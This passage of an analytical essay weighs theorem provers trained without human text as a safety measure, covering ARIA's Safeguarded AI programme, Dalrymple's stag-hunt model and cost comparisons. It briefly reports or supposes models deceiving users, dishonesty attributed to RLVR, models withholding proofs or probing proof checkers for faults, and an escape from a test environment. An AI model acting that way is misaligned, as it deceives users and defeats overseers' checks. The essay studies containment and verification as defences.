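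Dafny's high score is probably due in part to its automatic verifier, which fills in many routine steps without the AI's help. This is only a guess, because Tegmark doesn't say whether the problems were equally hard in all three languages. If it is right, conventional tools could make up for some of an isolated prover's weakness by leaving it fewer steps to find. Proving that a finished program is correct also seems much easier than writing one, and an isolated prover would only have to do the proving.

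#### Certificates for physical systems

Ammann doubts that a conventional proof will always be achievable for physical systems with neural controllers, and favours neural certificates for them, such as Lyapunov functions learned by a network.

In Fu and colleagues' comparison, a transformer trained without text fell 11 per cent short of the pretrained model on generated systems and 31 per cent short on published examples. Without text, the larger GPT-f model proved 26 per cent fewer theorems than the version pretrained on the most text. None of these comparisons measures the effect of text alone, but they suggest that on moderately hard problems a prover trained without text might find roughly two-thirds to nine-tenths as many proofs as a pretrained one.

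That loss would be tolerable for many purposes. When the prover fails, engineers can give it more time or choose a simpler controller that is easier to certify, but a mathematician who wants to settle a particular conjecture can't swap it for an easier one.

But some safety questions need research mathematics. Proving that a messaging program follows its encryption protocol is software verification, but the security of the encryption may depend on questions like the lattice questions Claude worked on. Large neural networks may raise equally hard questions. An isolated prover would probably help little with any of these, at least for a long time.

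### The missing comparison

None of these studies trains two provers with the same architecture and total computing power, one with internet text and one without. Polu and Sutskever came closest, but their pretrained models used much more computing power, and their method is six years old. Kripner and Straka consider it an open question whether small models that rely on search can compete with large language models at equal computing power. Their question is slightly different, since a small model can be pretrained and a large one can learn from axioms, but the same experiment could help answer both.

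A fair comparison would count pretraining as part of the training budget. If one prover uses 90 per cent of its budget training on web text and 10 per cent practising proofs, the other should use the whole of an equal budget practising proofs. It would run out of human examples almost at once, as GPT-f did, so it would need a program that generates an endless supply of new problems. Both provers should practise on these problems, since one might otherwise win just because its problems were better. A third prover, trained only on mathematics and code, would show whether degree 3 recovers most of the benefit.

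The measured loss of proving ability depends as much on the tests as on the training. Olympiad problems require the kind of insight that people write about at length, so they probably favour a prover trained on a lot of text. A fair set of tests would also include loop invariants, Lyapunov functions and proofs about large programs, and would record both how often each prover succeeds and how long it takes. An isolated prover would still be useful if it took ten times as long to certify a pump controller, but not if it never succeeded on anything larger.

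A university group could run a small version of this experiment. NanoProof's reinforcement learning took 45 hours on eight graphics processors, and Kripner and Straka have released its data, code and weights. Someone could rerun its training without the 10 billion tokens of web text, use the saved computing power for extra practice, and see how far the score of 50.8 per cent falls.

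## Would anyone use an isolated prover when pretrained models are available?

Anyone who needs a safety proof today can rent a pretrained model that will probably find more proofs than an isolated prover would, so they would need a strong reason to choose the isolated prover. Safeguarded AI, the £59 million programme that Dalrymple founded at ARIA, is a good test of whether people who worry about AI safety see such a reason. Dalrymple had argued in forum posts for keeping parts of a powerful system away from outside information, but his programme planned from the start to use pretrained models and later gave up training provers altogether.

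### One frontier model, three jobs

In the 2024 thesis, Dalrymple planned a "gatekeeper" whose modelling assistants, prover and certified system would all start as copies of one pretrained frontier model. As in his forum posts, he wanted to keep the assistants at roughly human level but let the prover become strongly superhuman. The prover, the most capable part of the plan, would therefore start with everything a frontier model had learned about people.

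Dalrymple's precautions applied to the workplace, not the training data. A single institution would do the fine-tuning, with strict confidentiality agreements and rules about devices to keep the weights and most of the algorithmic ideas from leaking. He expected the work to make AI misuse substantially easier if it succeeded.

In June 2025, ARIA offered £18 million to one non-profit organisation to do this. ARIA described a secure facility where frontier AI would stay contained while producing narrower systems with mathematical guarantees. Companies and universities could not host the work directly, but they could set up a separate non-profit. Applicants had to find at least £3.6 million elsewhere and predict how their results would improve over two years, allowing for the progress AI would make without them.

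Dalrymple wrote in the thesis that a system's safety is irrelevant unless people will accept that system in place of less safe ones, and he set up part of the programme to answer sceptics who expected the economy to adopt mainstream AI instead. Adoption would be harder for an isolated prover, because it would also have to compete with pretrained provers inside the same gatekeeper.

### How long would rivals wait?

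The first thesis includes a small game-theory model of this competition. Two players, such as rival countries, each choose between mainstream AI and a safe design. A player who chooses the safe design uses superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees, until research has made it safe to lift the restriction. If the research takes T years, and the player meanwhile gets a fraction α₀ of the value of unconstrained AI, the fraction of the total value that the player keeps is

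α = α₀(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ.

γ is 1/1.0533, which discounts future value at 5.33 per cent a year, the US interest rate at the time. γᵀ is the share of all discounted value that arrives after year T. Dalrymple hoped the research would actually take ten years and players would keep 16.9 per cent of the value in the meantime. That gives α = 0.169 × 0.405 + 0.595, or about 0.66.

He then assumed that mainstream AI has a 50 per cent chance of causing an accident that destroys all the value, compared with 0.6 per cent for the safe design. A cautious player has a 5 per cent chance of winning a race against a rival who uses mainstream AI. A player who loses to mainstream AI keeps a tenth of the value, provided there is no accident. These are one player's expected payoffs:

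| Player's choice | Rival chooses the safe design | Rival chooses mainstream AI |
|---|---|---|
| Safe design | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream AI | 0.51 | 0.28 |

The 0.51, for example, comes mostly from a 95 per cent chance of winning the race multiplied by a 50 per cent chance of avoiding an accident. The player does best by being cautious if the rival is cautious, since 0.66 is more than 0.51, and by racing if the rival races. Both players being cautious is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and so is both racing, because in either case neither player can gain by changing course alone.

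Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which cooperation can last as long as the players trust each other. If Dalrymple's other assumptions stay the same, the game is a stag hunt only when α is above about 0.505. Below that, it becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players would be better off cooperating but each gains by defecting. Below about 0.28, it becomes a deadlock, in which both prefer to race.

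Dalrymple's theory of change asked for less than 15 years of research and more than 5 per cent of unconstrained AI's value along the way. He hoped that after a successful programme people would expect 13 years and 6 per cent. Suppose, purely for illustration, that insisting on isolated provers added five years or halved the value. The thesis doesn't consider these cases, but its formula gives the following results:

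| Case | Years | Value kept meanwhile | α | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people expected in 2024, according to the thesis | 30 | 3% | 0.23 | Deadlock |
| Hoped-for expectation after the programme | 13 | 6% | 0.54 | Stag hunt |
| The same, five years slower | 18 | 6% | 0.43 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| The same, with half the value | 13 | 3% | 0.52 | Stag hunt |
| Hoped-for reality after the programme | 10 | 16.9% | 0.66 | Stag hunt |
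| The same, five years slower | 15 | 16.9% | 0.55 | Stag hunt |

Either change to the hoped-for expectation would miss one of Dalrymple's targets, but only the delay would end the stag hunt. At 13 years, α would be 0.509 even if the safe design earned nothing in the meantime, which is just enough to preserve the stag hunt. At 18 years, the players would have to keep about 19 per cent of the value to make up for the delay. So if isolation must make the prover either weaker or later, a weaker prover is much better in this model.

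Together, the two targets are also slightly too lenient. Fifteen years and 5 per cent give an α of 0.49, which is a prisoner's dilemma. This is easy to miss in the accessible version of the thesis, which describes the three games as separate ranges of years and percentages. It gives the stag hunt's range as 14 years or less and at least 50 per cent of the value, yet counts 13 years and 6 per cent as a stag hunt. Under the formula, the borders between the games are curves, so a shorter wait can make up for a lower percentage.

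The harm from delay depends heavily on the interest rate. At 1 per cent a year, a rate Dalrymple also uses for the distant future, 18 years and 6 per cent give an α of about 0.85, well inside the stag hunt. Governments that cared that much about the distant future could wait for an isolated prover, but investors who want their money back within a decade could not.

### ARIA stops training provers

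ARIA never awarded the £18 million. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, showed the same trend. He told colleagues that he would more likely than not have chosen none of the applicants. He said a dedicated team now seemed much less valuable because "we now expect many of these capabilities to come online soon by default". ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping at once, and they did.

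Dalrymple stopped because he expected other developers to supply capable provers soon. His reason did not concern whether those provers would be safe. The same reasoning supports work on isolated provers, because AI companies are very unlikely to produce one by default. One of ARIA's tests for a programme is whether its goal is unlikely to be achieved without ARIA's help. An isolated prover would pass this test more easily than another fine-tuned frontier model, though ARIA would also need to believe that the prover was worth having.

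The second thesis, which Ammann published in May 2026 as the new programme director, confirmed the change. She moved the £18 million to tooling, including modelling languages, proof infrastructure and ways for people to audit what AI produces. She also judged that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. That removed much of the practical purpose of the 2024 game, in which rivals agree to wait, so a prover now has to be good enough for customers to choose it without such an agreement.

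Later that month, ARIA offered £20 million for security software with machine-checked proofs. Three to six teams would each get about £2.5 million to £3.5 million and had to make AI central to their work. ARIA listed nine criteria for judging projects, including the realism of the threat model and the strength of the formal claim, but none concerned how the AI was trained. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), a letter inviting applications, Ammann told teams to "take whatever AI and tooling you can get your hands on".

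A team could use an isolated prover under these rules, and ARIA still accepts applications on a rolling basis, according to its funding page. But projects that only build tools are ineligible, so a team could not get funding just to train such a prover. It would also have to deliver secure software, in competition with teams using frontier models.

#### Will frontier models stay steerable?

Ammann's thesis assumes that AI agents can greatly speed up formal methods without anyone trusting them blindly, but she accepts that the size of the benefit depends on how aligned and reliable they are. She lists as an open question "whether we should assume frontier models remain reasonably steerable through 2030". ARIA plans to continue to monitor whether alignment methods still work as models become more capable or developers build them in new ways.

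The programme ends in 2027, three years before the date in that question. If the answer is no, anyone with a different prover could still use the programme's tools. However, ARIA has cancelled the part of the programme that was going to train a prover.

### Dalrymple's change of mind

Dalrymple himself has become much more optimistic about pretrained models. *Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* is a January 2026 dialogue in which he (as davidad) and Alfour disagree about whether language models have learned what it means to be good. Dalrymple says that from 2016 to 2023 he saw the self-taught game player AlphaZero as strong evidence that a system could have great strategic ability without any moral ability. He still thinks this is possible, but he now believes that the most efficient route to strategic ability involves learning "basically all human concepts" and making them more coherent,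 and that this makes alignment much easier.

If he is right, isolation removes what makes a capable system easier to align, and an isolated prover would resemble the AlphaZero-like systems he worried about earlier. But his claim is about strategic ability in general, and AlphaZero is also evidence that a system can do very well in a narrow formal domain without human concepts. A prover that only needs to find invariants for pump controllers may not need the efficient route.

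Gabriel Alfour was not persuaded. He said that language models regularly lie to him or try to deceive him, and that their answers about what is good contradict each other depending on how people ask. Dalrymple agreed that models still often deceived their users in 2026, but compared them to a student who has understood calculus and still makes mistakes in an exam. He also said that he had regained his confidence by talking to the models, and that this should make some readers very suspicious. His confidence is weak evidence for anyone deciding which prover to buy, because a model that had only learned what thoughtful people like to hear could have persuaded him just as well.

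Dalrymple, who had left ARIA, started his own alignment initiative in April 2026, according to the Center for Humane Technology. That summer he discussed ARIA's programme again on The Cognitive Revolution's podcast *Alignment with Awakening*. He said it treats unsafe AI "kind of like uranium". People put a huge general-purpose network inside a container, let it produce software or small neural networks along with proofs about them, and take out only what passes the check. So even for an AI that nobody trusts, he relies on containment and proof rather than on keeping it ignorant.

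According to the show notes, Dalrymple also no longer expects the world to agree to slow down, partly because of China's drive to make its own advanced chips. He now wants formal tools to help aligned AI systems prove things to one another and cooperate against rogue ones. In that plan, the aligned pretrained models would themselves be the provers.

The notes also quote him as telling developers "Do not do RLVR". In RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an automatic check decides whether the model succeeded. He blames it for dishonesty in OpenAI's o3. An isolated prover would learn almost entirely this way. Eight months earlier, he had recommended ARIA's toolkit to AI companies as a source of training tasks, because a proof kernel is harder to cheat than ordinary software tests. The two positions may be compatible if his main objection is to checks that a model can cheat.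 Whatever his objection, an isolated prover has no human notion of honesty for this training to damage.

Dalrymple now puts the chance of an AI catastrophe below 5 per cent. This isn't quite the accident risk in his 2024 model, but replacing the model's 50 per cent with 5 changes the results substantially. The safe design would then need an α above 0.96 to keep cooperation stable. Even if players kept 16.9 per cent of the value while they waited, they would accept a delay of only about eleven months. People who think mainstream AI is fairly safe have little reason to wait for anything safer, including an isolated prover.

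### Why people would fall back on pretrained models

AI companies have already paid for pretraining, and they recover that cost from customers who want help with all kinds of work. Someone who needs proofs pays only for the extra use. The developer of an isolated prover has to recover its entire training cost from customers who need proofs.

ARIA's cybersecurity projects show how large that cost could be for a small team. ARIA expects each team to spend up to £200,000 on computing in an average eight-week sprint. The main reinforcement learning for AlphaProof, which was not even strictly isolated, took about 80,000 TPU-days. If a TPU cost £30 a day to rent, that would come to £2.4 million, or twelve sprints' worth of computing.

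Time is also a problem. ARIA's teams choose a new target after each sprint to take advantage of better models as they appear. A team that spent its first year training a prover would miss about six sprints out of at most eight. By then the pretrained alternatives would have improved, perhaps after training on ARIA's open-source tools. The developers of an isolated prover could use the same tools, but would start much later.

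Using one model for modelling and proving is also convenient. Suppose a team wants to verify the part of a server that handles remote logins through SSH, one of ARIA's suggested targets. SSH is specified in several long technical documents written in English. A pretrained model can read them, draft the formal specification, write the program and attempt the proof. If the proof fails because a loop in the program is hard to verify, the model can rewrite the loop. With an isolated prover, a second system has to do everything except the proof, and the two have to exchange formulas each time something goes wrong.

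ARIA faced this problem with hardware too. It explains in its call that the only specification of how a processor behaves is often a manual hundreds of pages long, which can be ambiguous. An isolated prover can't help with the manuals, and working through them may well take longer than the proof.

The proof checker also makes it hard for the seller of an isolated prover to charge extra. A small kernel can check a proof "regardless of how it was discovered", in the words of ARIA's call, and an isolated prover and a pretrained one may produce identical certificates for the same theorem. A buyer who looks only at certificates has no reason to pay more for one of them. The added protection against theft or manipulation benefits the prover's operators and the public more than it benefits the buyer, and markets tend to undersupply that kind of benefit unless someone requires it or pays for it.

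### Where isolation could still win

#### Buyers and regulators

A large buyer or a regulator could require isolation. ARIA's cancelled call is a partial precedent. It set no conditions on training data, but it did set them on who could develop a prover, how securely they had to work and who would oversee them, which shows that a funder may care about more than the finished proof. There is also a precedent for restricting the data. OpenAI removed hazardous biology from the training data of an open-weights model, though that subject is much narrower than knowledge of people.

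The newer cybersecurity call also requires teams to publish their specifications and proofs, and to let an independent group of attackers watch them build the software. A buyer who wanted isolation could ask for the training data and code as well. If the developers had trained the prover deterministically, an inspector could repeat the training and check that it produced the same weights. This would be quite practical for a prover as small as NanoProof, but for a very large model it would cost about as much as building the model again.

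Regulators would still have to decide that the extra safety justified losing the proofs an isolated prover couldn't find. If a rule requiring isolation led engineers to leave a hospital's infusion pump unverified because the permitted prover was too weak, patients might be worse off. A regulator could avoid this by requiring isolation only for provers that also design the systems they certify, because those provers could do more harm with knowledge of people and the world.

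#### Narrow proving in large volumes

A small prover can be cheaper when someone needs a great many similar proofs. Suppose an isolated prover costs £50,000 to train and then a penny per proof, while a pretrained model costs 50 pence per proof. The isolated prover becomes cheaper after about 102,000 proofs. A company that certifies one new pump controller a month would never need that many.

An isolated prover would pay for itself quickly in a machine that needs a new proof before every action. Dalrymple's first thesis describes such a design, known as a black-box simplex architecture. Before the main controller acts, a verifier must show that a simple backup controller would very likely be able to return the machine to safety afterwards. If the verifier fails or runs out of time, the backup takes over at once, relying on the proof from the previous step. A controller that acts ten times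 a second needs 864,000 of these checks a day, so at the prices above an isolated prover would pay for itself in under three hours. A large language model would probably also be too slow to do these checks.

Ammann's neural certificates are another promising case, because a network that learns a Lyapunov function for one power grid can train on the grid's equations without human text. Laurent and Platzer's tiny network for loop invariants and the transformers that Alfarano and colleagues trained on generated equations already work this way, which shows that developers will leave out human text when they don't need it.

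Small provers don't have to be isolated, however. The 2-billion-parameter Qwen model that Fu and colleagues tested is also fairly cheap to run, and it found more Lyapunov functions than a transformer trained without text. In some real-time systems, an ordinary program may do the whole check without a neural network. Where a tiny isolated network is cheaper, the safety gain is modest, because a network that can only propose Lyapunov functions was unlikely to manipulate anyone in the first place.

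#### A loss of trust in frontier models

Isolation would be much more attractive if the answer to Ammann's question about steerability turned out to be no. Suppose that in 2029 several companies found their best models withholding proofs or searching for faults in proof checkers. A sound checker would still reject false proofs, but engineers could no longer assume that a problem was hard because a model had failed to prove it. They might then prefer a weaker prover that had no information about who was using it or what its proofs were for.

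They would probably try tighter containment first, because it lets them keep the models they already have. ARIA is also inviting teams to verify the proof checkers themselves, which would leave fewer faults for a hostile prover to find. An isolated prover would appeal mainly to people who no longer trusted the container as well as the model, perhaps after an escape like the one from OpenAI's test environment in July 2026.

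Those people would need the isolated prover quickly, but training a good one could take years, so someone would have to start while pretrained models still seemed trustworthy and few customers were asking for an alternative. A company would find that hard to justify, so the money would more likely come from a government or a charity that saw the prover as insurance.
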